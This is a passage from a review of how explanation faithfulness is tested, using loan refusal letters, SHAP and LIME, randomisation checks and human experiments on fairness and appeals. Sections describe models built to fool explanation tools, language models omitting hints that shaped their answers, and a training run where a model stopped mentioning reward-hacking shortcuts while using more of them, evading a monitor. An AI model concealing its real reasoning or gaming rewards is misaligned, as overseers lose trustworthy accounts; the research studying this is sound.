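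*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example of how the two can conflict. A bank refuses an applicant with missed payments, many recent applications, a short credit history and high card use. Compared with someone the bank would approve, the missed payments add 3 to the applicant's risk score and the applications add 2.5. The short history and high card use add 4, but only when they occur together. The total is 9.5, and the refusal letter can name two reasons.

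| Reasons named | Risk left after replacing them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Risk from them alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, recent applications | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Credit history, card use | 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Card use, missed payments | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |

Comprehensiveness ranks the third letter first, because replacing card use is enough to remove the whole joint penalty. Sufficiency ranks it last, because high card use adds nothing without a short history. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because comprehensiveness measures what the refusal depended on, while sufficiency measures what would have been enough to produce it.

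A third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each feature a number. The tester makes a change $I$ to the input, uses the explanation's numbers $\phi$ to predict how far the score will move, and averages the squared errors:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\right)^2\right]$$

In the same example, whether SHAP or a simpler method scores better depends on which changes the tester makes. SHAP splits the joint penalty and gives history and card use 2 each. The simpler method measures the effect of replacing each feature alone and gives them 4 each. If the tester changes one feature at a time, SHAP has an infidelity of 2 and the simpler method has a perfect 0. If the tester only replaces history and card use together, SHAP correctly predicts a fall of 4, while the simpler method predicts 8.

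Some tests are easy to pass. One common test checks whether the features' shares add up to the right total, and Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to have this property, such as SHAP, pass automatically. One of the five tests in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) measures how well the shares line up with the changes in the prediction, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the tester uses a correlation for this, the overall size of the shares doesn't affect the result, so an explanation of Ruth's score could understate every feature's effect tenfold and still get a perfect result.

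### What to put in a feature's place

A tester can't just delete an applicant's income, because the model requires a number there. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 explanation methods on an image-recognition model and found that their ranking depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels.

They also proved that this happens with linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Suppose one input has a weight of 1 and a value of 10, and another has a weight of 5 and a value of 1. Replacing each value with zero moves the output by 10 and 5, so the first input looks more important. Adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to each value moves the output by 0.5 and 2.5 on average, so the second looks more important. A company that sells an explanation method could pick whichever replacement makes its product look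 best.

Replacement can also create applicants who could not exist. If a tester gives a 20-year-old the average applicant's credit history, the file may describe someone who started borrowing in early childhood. The training data contains no such case, so the model's output may reflect the strangeness of the file more than the importance of credit history. Picard and colleagues found this problem in the insertion test, which starts from a blank image and adds back the pixels ranked highest. The test's rankings were fairly stable, but 80% of the score came from images unlike anything in the training data.

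In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed getting around this by removing the top features from all the data, retraining the model, and measuring how much accuracy it loses. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) applied this test to five explanation methods using records of 30,000 credit card customers. No method did clearly better than the others, and Katakam concludes that they all identify comparably important features.

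But the model had little accuracy to lose. It was right 77.4% of the time, and predicting that nobody would default would have been right about 78% of the time, since about 22% of the customers in this dataset defaulted. As the researcher removed up to half of the features, accuracy averaged between about 75% and 77%, whichever method was used to choose them. A test like this could hardly have distinguished a good ranking from a poor one. It also uses new models to measure which features matter across all customers, so it can't show whether one customer's letter matches the model used to refuse her.

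Researchers can also optimise a method directly for the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the ranking of features to score well on insertion and on deletion, which removes the top-ranked features first. A high score then mainly shows that the optimisation worked, so the paper also uses other measures, including the smallest change that alters the model's answer.

### Randomising the model

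If an explanation stays the same when the model is replaced with a different one, it can't be describing the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to build two tests for methods that highlight the important parts of an image.

1. Train a model and produce an explanation of one of its outputs.
2. Replace the numbers the model has learned with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back.
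3. Produce the explanation again at each stage and measure how similar it is to the original.

In the second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a new model until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its explanations with those of the model trained on the correct labels.

The pictures produced by two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the model. Those produced by simple gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, did change. Integrated Gradients fell in between. Its pictures still showed the outline of a bird after much of the model was random, but the signs showing which pixels counted for or against the answer no longer matched the originals. An edge detector, which uses no model at all, produced pictures much like those of the methods that failed.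 These results showed that judging explanations by whether they looked sensible, as people often had, could be very misleading.

Ruth's bank could run the test by shuffling the points in its scorecard. If its software still produced the same letter, the reasons in it could not have come from the scorecard.

Passing the test proves much less. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that random noise gets excellent scores, because one noisy picture never resembles the next. A bank that chose its reasons at random would also pass. The paper also explains why a faithful explanation may change only slightly. If the early layers of a network ignore the sky in a photograph, the sky stays irrelevant even when a tester randomises the later layers. Guided Backpropagation did badly on randomisation but clearly beat simple gradients when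 Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the effect.

The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) introduced new tasks with several objects in each image, and Guided Backpropagation passed the test on them. The test is therefore good for catching explanations that ignore the model completely, but how much an explanation changes is a poor basis for ranking the rest.

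### Planting a known answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real model's output, so some researchers create data in which they do know it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did this by modifying existing datasets. Katakam invented 5,000 cases with 20 features each, of which only five or six affected the outcome. One set used a simple weighted sum, one used curves such as squares and sines, and one used features that mattered mainly in combination. The results for the two best-known methods were:

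| Data | SHAP: match with true ranking (1 is perfect) | LIME: match with true ranking | SHAP: credit given to irrelevant features | LIME: credit given to irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.64 | 0.70 | 16% | 17% |
| Curves | 0.51 | 0.36 | 41% | 62% |
| Combinations | 0.47 | 0.23 | 50% | 63% |

LIME did well on the first set and badly on the others because it fits a weighted sum around each case. Katakam's method gave irrelevant features the least credit on all three sets, but still gave them 40% on the set with combinations.

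All the methods may be better than these figures suggest. The planted answer describes how Katakam generated the data, which may differ from what the network learned. Katakam added random noise to the outcomes, yet on the two harder sets the networks fitted their training data perfectly. To do that, they probably learned some accidental patterns in the irrelevant features. If so, an explanation that credits those features would be right. *AttributionLab* (2023) gives a clear example of the same problem. A network reached 100% accuracy using only the planted objects at the edge of the image, so a faithful explanation would have lost marks for leaving out the one in the centre. The researchers therefore designed the network by hand as well as the data, though they warn that hand-built networks may not be typical.

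Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set it appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the animal. In a second it appeared on half of each, and in a third it never appeared. The network trained on the first set performed much worse when the watermark no longer predicted the animal, which showed that the network had relied on it.

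Five explanation methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much credit that area received, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. A highlighted watermark therefore didn't show that the network had learned to use it as a clue. Some of the credit may still have been faithful, since the network trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images containing one. Scorecards have no bright edges to attract credit, so the result may not carry over to lending.

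According to *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), many planted tests also lack realistic correlations between relevant and irrelevant features. These correlations produce "suppressors", features that don't predict the outcome on their own but help a model use another feature. Suppose a bank records card balances on different days, and most people owe more just before payday. The date doesn't predict repayment, but a model can use it to adjust the balance for when it was recorded.

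*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents a method that assigns less importance to suppressors and outperformed the alternatives on a benchmark with planted ground truth. The method is better for a scientist who wants to know what predicts repayment, but it might be worse for a refused applicant, because the model did use the date and American lenders must give reasons that describe what they actually scored.

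### Making small changes to the input

Two nearly identical applicants should usually get similar explanations. To test this, researchers make $m$ small changes $\delta_k$ to a person's data and measure how far the explanation moves on average:

$$\text{instability}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lVert \phi(x+\delta_k)-\phi(x)\rVert$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of shares for the original data. If Ruth's recorded card use changed from 60% to 59%, she would get the same points and the same SHAP shares, so the instability would be zero.

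The test can penalise an explanation for being accurate. If an applicant's card use falls from 30% to 29%, their score on Ruth's scorecard rises by ten points, and the SHAP share for card use jumps from −5 to +5. The explanation changes suddenly because the score does. The test can also reward a useless explanation. A bank would get a perfect result by sending every applicant the same letter.

That bank would fail the randomisation test, so it makes sense to run both tests. But even together they can't establish that the reasons are right. A bank that named the three features that mattered least would pass both, because its letters would change if someone scrambled the model, and similar applicants would get similar letters. Only a test that measures the features' effects would show that the letters named the wrong ones.

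### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four real datasets. They measured agreement partly by the share of top features that two methods had in common. They found that the methods often disagreed, and that data scientists tended to choose between them by rules of thumb.

In the example of the applicant with four problems, SHAP's top two reasons are missed payments and recent applications, while the simpler method's are credit history and card use. Each method correctly calculates what it was designed to calculate, so disagreement between methods doesn't prove that one is wrong. Two methods could also agree without either being useful.

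When explanation methods disagree, an organisation can choose which explanation to give. In 2022, Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued that this choice makes after-the-fact explanations unsuitable when the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests, as a bank and a refused applicant often do. The bank chooses the method, its settings and the comparison group, and can keep the explanation that is hardest to dispute. The applicant can't show that a different explanation is the true one, because there is no agreed standard for judging which is true. An authority with enough access to check the explanation could examine the model directly instead.

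The argument is strongest when a bank can choose after seeing the case. A regulator could weaken it by requiring banks to fix these choices in advance and then rerunning a sample of letters. Shanklin and colleagues propose deriving the choices from the purpose of the explanation. They apply this approach to a procedure for refusal letters that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022, and for which the bank later filed a patent application. The procedure uses a version of SHAP that compares the refused applicant with one approved profile. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated it with a profile better than three quarters of applicants on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a comparison with someone who only just qualifies, because the letter should tell people where they fell short. The choice matters because reason codes can reverse when the comparison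 group changes.

The computer tests could not settle how a letter should treat features that work together, such as history and card use. The law requires banks to state the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect between features. A fixed rule would stop banks from picking a convenient answer case by case, though someone would still have to justify it.

### Models built to deceive

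In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that an organisation could go further and build a model that deceives the explanation software. LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies of a person's data, many of which don't resemble real people. Slack and colleagues exploited this with a program in three parts:

- a discriminatory rule, such as one that decides by race alone
- a harmless rule that uses an unrelated feature
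- a detector that separates real people from altered copies

The program applied the discriminatory rule to real people and the harmless rule to the copies. In tests on criminal justice and credit data, the explanations mostly pointed to harmless features, although race or gender determined the real decisions.

One defence is to keep the altered copies realistic, so that the detector can't recognise them. Christopher Anders and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2020 and proved how freely someone could manipulate explanations without changing a model's behaviour on real data. Another defence is to look at the decisions themselves. A rule that decides by race alone would be obvious from the bank's approval rates, whatever SHAP showed, but a small penalty hidden inside an otherwise sensible model would be much harder to spot.

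Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, conclude that after-the-fact methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model treats groups fairly. They argue that data on inputs and outputs can't establish what caused a decision without further causal assumptions. This is a good argument against accepting a clean SHAP chart as proof that a model is fair. Investigators can still treat a suspicious chart as a lead and follow it up with other evidence.

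### Whether explanations are equally good for everyone

An explanation method can have a high average score and still serve some groups badly. Suppose LIME's simple formula agrees with a bank's model on 95% of cases near a typical older applicant but only 80% near a typical younger one. The formula would misrepresent the model four times as often for the younger applicant. A tester can find such a gap by calculating a faithfulness score separately for each group. Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues did this in 2022 on tasks from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice, and found significant differences between groups.

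Popoola and Sheppard propose a broader requirement. People who are alike in every relevant respect should get the same explanations, whatever group they belong to:

$$\Pr(e\mid r,a)=\Pr(e\mid r,b)$$

The two sides are the chances that someone with relevant features $r$ gets explanation $e$ as a member of group $a$ and as a member of group $b$. In their example, two applicants with the same finances both get a loan, but the explanations show that the model counted debt more heavily against one of them, which a comparison of approval rates would miss.

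The two requirements can conflict. If a model counts debt more heavily against one group, a faithful explanation has to show the difference, and making the explanations equal would hide it. The survey describes a method, developed by its own authors, that penalizes a model during training when its explanations vary by group. An auditor would need to check that the penalty changes how the model treats people as well as its explanations.

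Popoola and Sheppard also want every group to be equally able to understand explanations and act on them. They find that no existing metric measures this.

### Reasons written by language models

A bank could ask a language model to write its refusal letters, as Górski suggests. The letters may read better than a SHAP chart, but a fluent explanation may not match what influenced the decision. Researchers usually test this by introducing a known influence on the decision and checking whether the written reasons mention it.

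In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and almost never mentioned the pattern in their written reasoning. Anthropic researchers ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length before answering. They added hints to the questions and examined the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

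Such tests catch only the influences that researchers think of planting. Omitting an influence is less serious if it was trivial, since no explanation can list everything, but a hint that changed the answer was not trivial.

A more recent design is closer to automated decisions about people. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), language models explain the outputs of separate prediction models, including one for German credit and one for the risk that defendants will reoffend. The researchers retrain the prediction model without its most important feature, such as the loan amount. A language model that relies on general knowledge about lending may still write that the loan was too large, although the prediction model no longer receives the amount.

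To score an explanation, an evaluator derives five predictions from it. Each pairs a change to the person's data with the result that the explanation implies. For Ruth, one prediction might be that she would be approved if her card use were 20%. This is a good test because it turns prose into something a computer can check. One weakness is that the same small language model, Qwen3-8B, both writes the explanations and derives the predictions, so it could make the same mistake when reading a letter that it made when writing it.

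Training can make written reasons less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

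The use of suspicious words fell much faster than the share of shortcuts the model mentioned, which dropped from 88.8% at the start to 63.6% at the end. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same period, so a monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown an improvement while the problem grew. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model discuss them less.

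If a bank trained a model to make decisions and write the reasons in refusal letters, and penalised it whenever those reasons mentioned a postcode, the model might learn to stop mentioning postcodes while still using them. The bank would do better to change the postcode, rerun the decision and see whether the result changes.

### Why faithfulness does not show usefulness

The SHAP-based letter to the applicant with four problems would name missed payments and recent applications. Suppose the card use on file is wrong, as it was for Ruth. Correcting it would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either feature named in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the letter correctly names the two largest SHAP shares but gives the applicant no reason to check the card use figure.

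Switching to comprehensiveness would put card use in the letter but leave out recent applications, where the mistake could just as easily be. Any ranking by influence has this problem, because a feature's effect on the score doesn't show whether the bank recorded that feature correctly. None of the tests above checks whether the file is accurate.

Even if the letter listed all four features with the bank's figures, the applicant would have to notice the wrong figure. Rerunning the model can't show how many people would notice it.

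## Controlled experiments with people

To learn how many people would notice a wrong figure, researchers have to show people one and count those who notice. In a controlled experiment, they assign people to groups at random, give each group a different explanation or none, and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from what the researchers changed.

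Few of the best-known experiments on explanations have counted the mistakes people found in their own cases. Researchers more often measure whether people can predict a model's output, whether they follow its advice, and whether they call a decision fair or say they would appeal. The same explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Predicting a model and correcting it

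Experiments from 2018 to 2021 shaped many of the research questions. Several studied people who use a model's advice rather than people whose applications it has turned down. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results, much as Ruth's scorecard adds up points. Some saw these amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, so only the presentation varied.

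The last flats were included to test whether people would notice the model's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it did not account for how unusual that combination was. The table gives the differences between groups, calculated from the published test statistics, in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

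| Task | Comparison | First experiment (1,250 people) | Second experiment (750 people, lower prices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what the model will say | Visible two-feature model against the other three versions | About 0.9 better | About 1.0 better |
| Follow the model on ordinary flats | Visible two-feature model against hidden eight-feature model | No significant difference | No significant difference |
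| Correct the price of the three-bathroom flat | Visible models against hidden ones | About 0.2 worse | About 0.3 worse |

People who could see how the simple model worked understood it much better but did not use it any better. On ordinary flats, they would have done better on average by copying the model's price than by adjusting it.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw any model, and those who then saw the workings were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures on the screen had earlier distracted people from the odd flats. In the fourth experiment, they therefore warned half of the 800 participants when a flat had an unusual combination of rooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the workings again corrected the price less, by about a third of a standard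 deviation, but the difference was not significant among those who were warned.

A published scorecard might therefore help Ruth predict her score but distract her from the 60%. The experiments don't show this directly, because participants had correct facts about each flat and had to notice a bad rule, while Ruth has to notice a wrong fact. The warning also told people where to look, which a bank can't do when it doesn't know which figure is wrong. But the bank could ask applicants to write down their own income and card balance before showing them the figures on file. The third experiment makes this worth trying, though it differed from the first two in other ways, including a shorter training phase.

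### Accepting advice, right or wrong

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Explanations did not significantly change this result.

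Newer experiments suggest that the effect depends on the kind of explanation and on how accurate people think the model is. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) concerns software that predicts the outcome of business processes already under way. When participants saw which features mattered most, their agreement with the model fell by 0.27 points, a small to medium effect (0.296). The fall was not statistically significant in the group with the high-accuracy model, and the paper suggests that these explanations make people more sceptical mainly when accuracy is low. That would be sensible, but the evidence for it is thin, because an effect can miss significance in a subgroup just because it has fewer participants.

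Counterfactual explanations improved performance in the same experiment, although participants found them less satisfying and less simple than rule-based explanations. A bank that chose the explanations in its letters by customer satisfaction could easily pick the less useful kind.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked participants' eyes as they decided whether to accept an AI's recommendations about shift plans. Participants welcomed explanations, and four linked them to greater trust or willingness to act on the advice. But explanations didn't significantly change how often participants accepted the advice or how confident they felt. Participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which suggests that they read the reasons instead of checking the plan. This matters even though acceptance didn't rise, because any mistake would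 have been in the plan.

Letting people question a system doesn't by itself stop them from relying on it too much. In 2025, Gaole He and colleagues compared a conversational interface for explanations with a dashboard showing similar information. People who used the conversational interface understood the system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much, and a version that used a large language model increased this overreliance. This is a reason for caution about the repeated questioning that Huang and Grote recommend, although their applicants would be asking questions to find grounds to object.

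The findings on overreliance apply less to Ruth than to the bank employee who reviews her complaint with the computer's reasons on the screen. Ruth has strong grounds to suspect the decision because she was refused a loan, whereas the employee is taking the computer's advice and has little cause to doubt it.

### Reasons with no content

Explanations might also persuade people regardless of their content. In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if they were given no reason and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information. A real reason, being in a rush, raised agreement only slightly further, to 94%. With twenty pages, however, the empty reason worked no better than none. People seemed to consider what the reason was when the favour meant a longer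 wait.

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues divided 30 people into three groups, who used a nutrition app with real explanations, empty ones or none. People trusted the app about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. With so few people, though, the study could have missed even a fairly large difference between the two.

A much larger experiment included an empty reason for decisions by public authorities. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three cases: an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's course. Each participant read about decisions made either by officials or by computer, with one of five kinds of reason:

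| Group | What participants read besides the outcome |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Placebo | The authority followed the "applicable regulations" |
| Abstract rule | The general criteria |
| Causal | The criteria, and how they applied to this person |
| Counterfactual | The criteria, and what would have led to a different result |

Each of the ten combinations had more than 400 participants. Overall, participants rated decisions by computer as less fair than decisions by officials. They rated decisions as fairer when the reasons given were about the individual case than when there were no reasons or more formal, abstract ones. Reasons about the individual case raised ratings more for automated decisions than for human ones, and in some cases nearly eliminated the difference between the two.

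These ratings suggest that content matters to people, which supports the case for organisations giving more than stock phrases. But the groups that received individual reasons also received the general criteria, so they had more to read, and the extra length could explain their higher ratings. A sixth group given an equally long text of irrelevant detail would have helped test this. Even if content does raise the ratings, they don't show whether people could tell a good reason from a bad one.

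### Judging whether a refusal is fair

Research on decision subjects draws on an older psychology of justice, which separates the fairness of the information people get from the fairness of the procedure and of the outcome. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, applied it to invented cases such as refused loans, higher car insurance premiums and frozen bank accounts. They compared four styles of explanation:

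- **Input influence:** a feature attribution
- **Sensitivity:** a counterfactual for each fact
- **Case-based:** a similar past customer and what happened to them
- **Demographic:** how people of the same age, sex or occupation fared

Nineteen people first talked through the cases in a laboratory. Some objected to any judgment based on statistics about others. One approved of a loan refusal because the explanation also told the borrower how much more income he would have needed. That reaction shows how recourse can make a refusal feel fair, whether or not it is justified.

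In an online experiment, 325 people each saw a single style, or no explanation, across twelve cases. In a second, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person. The published test statistics imply the following effects:

| Judgment | People saw one style | People compared four styles |
|---|---|---|
| The process was fair | 3% of the variation in ratings (loans only) | 8% (loans), 5% (insurance) |
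| The factors were appropriate | 6% | 4% (loans), 7% (insurance) |
| The person deserved the outcome | Not significant | 8% (loans only) |

The style of explanation hardly mattered unless people could compare styles. When they could, case-based explanations did worst, especially compared with sensitivity-based ones. A refused applicant normally gets one letter from one bank, so the first column, where people saw only one style, is the better guide to how she would react. These tests compare the styles only with one another, so they don't show whether any of them is better than no explanation.

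Binns and colleagues also found that people who said they understood a decision were more likely to say that its subject deserved it (a correlation of 0.36, where 1 would be perfect). The researchers hadn't expected this link, because they suspected that judgments about what someone deserves depend more on the facts that go into a decision than on the process. Understanding may make people more accepting, or people who already agree with a decision may say they understand it. The researchers didn't test whether participants actually understood the decisions.

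The type of decision also affects which explanations people value. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants rated complete explanations highest overall and counterfactuals second worst for being sufficient and understandable. But for a refused loan, a counterfactual about income and employment was among the most popular choices.

### Explanation, oversight and the right to contest

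European law treats human review and the right to contest a decision as safeguards alongside information, but most experiments have varied only the explanation. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) varied all three in descriptions of a fictional lender's approval process. They preregistered their hypotheses and randomly assigned 267 people to a scenario about either a holiday loan or a home loan.

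Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness, and a right to contest raised ratings of procedural fairness. Participants who gave higher ratings on either measure also tended to give higher ratings of overall fairness. Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight or the size of the stakes made a difference. A sample of 267 could miss a modest effect, so this doesn't show that people are indifferent to oversight. A further exploratory analysis suggested that oversight may have lowered people's confidence that the process was consistent and unbiased.

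Even with a formal right of appeal, some participants gave low ratings for having a voice or any influence on the outcome. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues in which no appeal design made people see the process as fairer. They report another by Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues in which explaining an outcome improved people's view of the information but led them to question the procedure.

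An applicant who learns that a bank marked her down for her postcode should think less of its procedure, so Schoeffer's result should not be read as a failure. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) proposes studying explanations together with the right to contest, and including the reasons for building and using the system. An experiment of this kind would have to count a well-founded objection as a success, even when it comes with a low fairness rating.

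### Court rulings and the wish to appeal

A study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, reported in November 2026, measured the wish to appeal directly. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release, 859 adults in the UK imagined that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales:

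| Rating | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked); 4.33 (how it reached this recommendation) |

The press release gives no standard deviations. If answers about appealing had a standard deviation of 1.5, which would be unremarkable on such a scale, each fall would be a little over half a standard deviation, a substantial effect for a short text. Even so, both groups that got an explanation still leaned towards appealing, with averages above the midpoint of 4.

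The researchers attribute 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to a feeling of being respected. One of them, Marius Claudy, says explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand. That may be so, but the experiment randomised explanations but not the feeling of respect. Someone who comes to trust a court for another reason might also say it treated them with respect.

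### Understanding or acquiescence

Fewer appeals could be good for the people concerned. Appeals take time and money, and a person who learns that the ruling was sound is better off accepting it. An explanation could also correct a false belief, such as that the computer decided alone. But people might drop a good case because the court was courteous to them.

Two of the Dublin results suggest that acquiescence played some part. A general explanation of how an AI works gives people very little basis for judging whether the ruling in their own case was right, yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, compared with 0.93 for an explanation of the recommendation itself. The other result concerns feeling respected, which is a reaction to how the court treats someone and is not evidence of whether it got the facts right.

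The average intention to appeal can't settle the matter. Suppose that 100 people lose in court and 20 of the rulings are wrong.

| What people get | Appeals against the 20 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 80 sound rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| An explanation that helps them judge the ruling | 18 | 26 | 44 |
| An explanation that only calms them | 9 | 35 | 44 |

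Both explanations cut appeals from 60 to 44. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to subtract the share of sound rulings that people appeal from the share of wrong rulings that they appeal. Without an explanation, people appeal 60% of each, so the difference is zero. It rises to about 58 percentage points with the first explanation and stays near 1 with the second.

An experiment can measure whether explanations help people challenge wrong decisions only if researchers assign the errors at random, as in a test of refusal letters with planted errors. Participants should also have something to lose. A researcher could pay people £5 to type up fifty handwritten receipts and have a program reject some of the work, with half of the rejections mistaken. The rejected workers would get one of four replies: no reason, an empty reason, a general account of the program, or a list of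 the entries it had marked as wrong. An appeal would cost 50p and win back the £5 if the typing was correct.

If the list helps people understand, those who got it should appeal more often when the program was wrong and less often when it was right. If every reply lowers appeals equally in both situations, the explanations are calming people without informing them. The researcher should also ask the workers, before they decide whether to appeal, if they think the rejection was correct. Someone who says it was wrong but doesn't appeal has given up, while someone who wrongly says it was correct has believed a bad explanation. (The researcher would have to pay everyone with a mistaken rejection afterwards.)

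### Imagined losses and real ones

The Dublin participants hadn't lost a case, and Binns's participants judged refusals given to fictional people. Binns and colleagues point out that nobody in their experiments could ask for a review or appeal. People who have actually lost a case or been refused may read more carefully because the decision matters to them, or less carefully because they are upset, so it is hard to guess whether the effects would be larger or smaller for them.

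*The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background*, a survey of 189 defendants in Dutch criminal courts, suggests that the link between fairness and protest holds in real cases as well as imagined ones. Defendants who felt that the court had treated them more fairly trusted judges more (a standardised coefficient of 0.50) and had weaker intentions to protest against the outcome (−0.45). The judges were human, and nobody assigned fair treatment at random, so defendants who were content with their sentence may have remembered the hearing more favourably. American participants in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* rated judges who used AI as less fair and less legitimate than judges who relied on their own expertise. Explanations may therefore have to overcome more suspicion in an AI case than in an ordinary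 hearing.

Online samples can also differ from the people who receive real decisions. Henning and Langenbach matched their participants to the German population by age, gender and education, but kept only those who passed two attention checks. Such checks are good practice for measuring how a text affects people who read it, but they exclude people who skim, who also receive letters from banks. In Binns's larger experiment, only a quarter of the participants had ever applied for a loan.

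Research on people's real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (2026) found no studies from UK justice settings on how an AI-assisted process affected the person whose case it handled. Evaluators had mostly asked the staff who operate the tools about time saved and their satisfaction with the results.

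## Interviews and surveys of affected people and experts

An experiment can show which of several letters people prefer, but the researchers have already decided what goes in each letter. Interviewers can ask people what they would have wanted instead. The answers come from fewer people and are harder to compare, but they can reveal needs the researchers hadn't thought of.

### Lawyers judge four explanations

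For *The explanation dialogues*, researchers contacted about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers then held six interviews of about half an hour each. The experts read about a fictional bank whose model had refused a customer a loan, and answered the questionnaire as if they were the bank's in-house legal adviser. Each expert judged a chart of SHAP values averaged over all customers, plus two explanations of the individual refusal, chosen at random from three.

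| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Main reaction | Would it help the customer contest the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP averaged over all customers | 9 | Says nothing about this customer | No |
| SHAP for this customer | 8 | Somewhat useful, but the chart is confusing | Evenly split |
| DiCE: two counterfactuals in a table | 6 | Shows which features mattered, but not how the software chose the examples | Yes, by a small majority |
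| LORE: one rule that led to refusal and one that would lead to approval | 4 | Anything from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible" | Evenly split between no and unsure |

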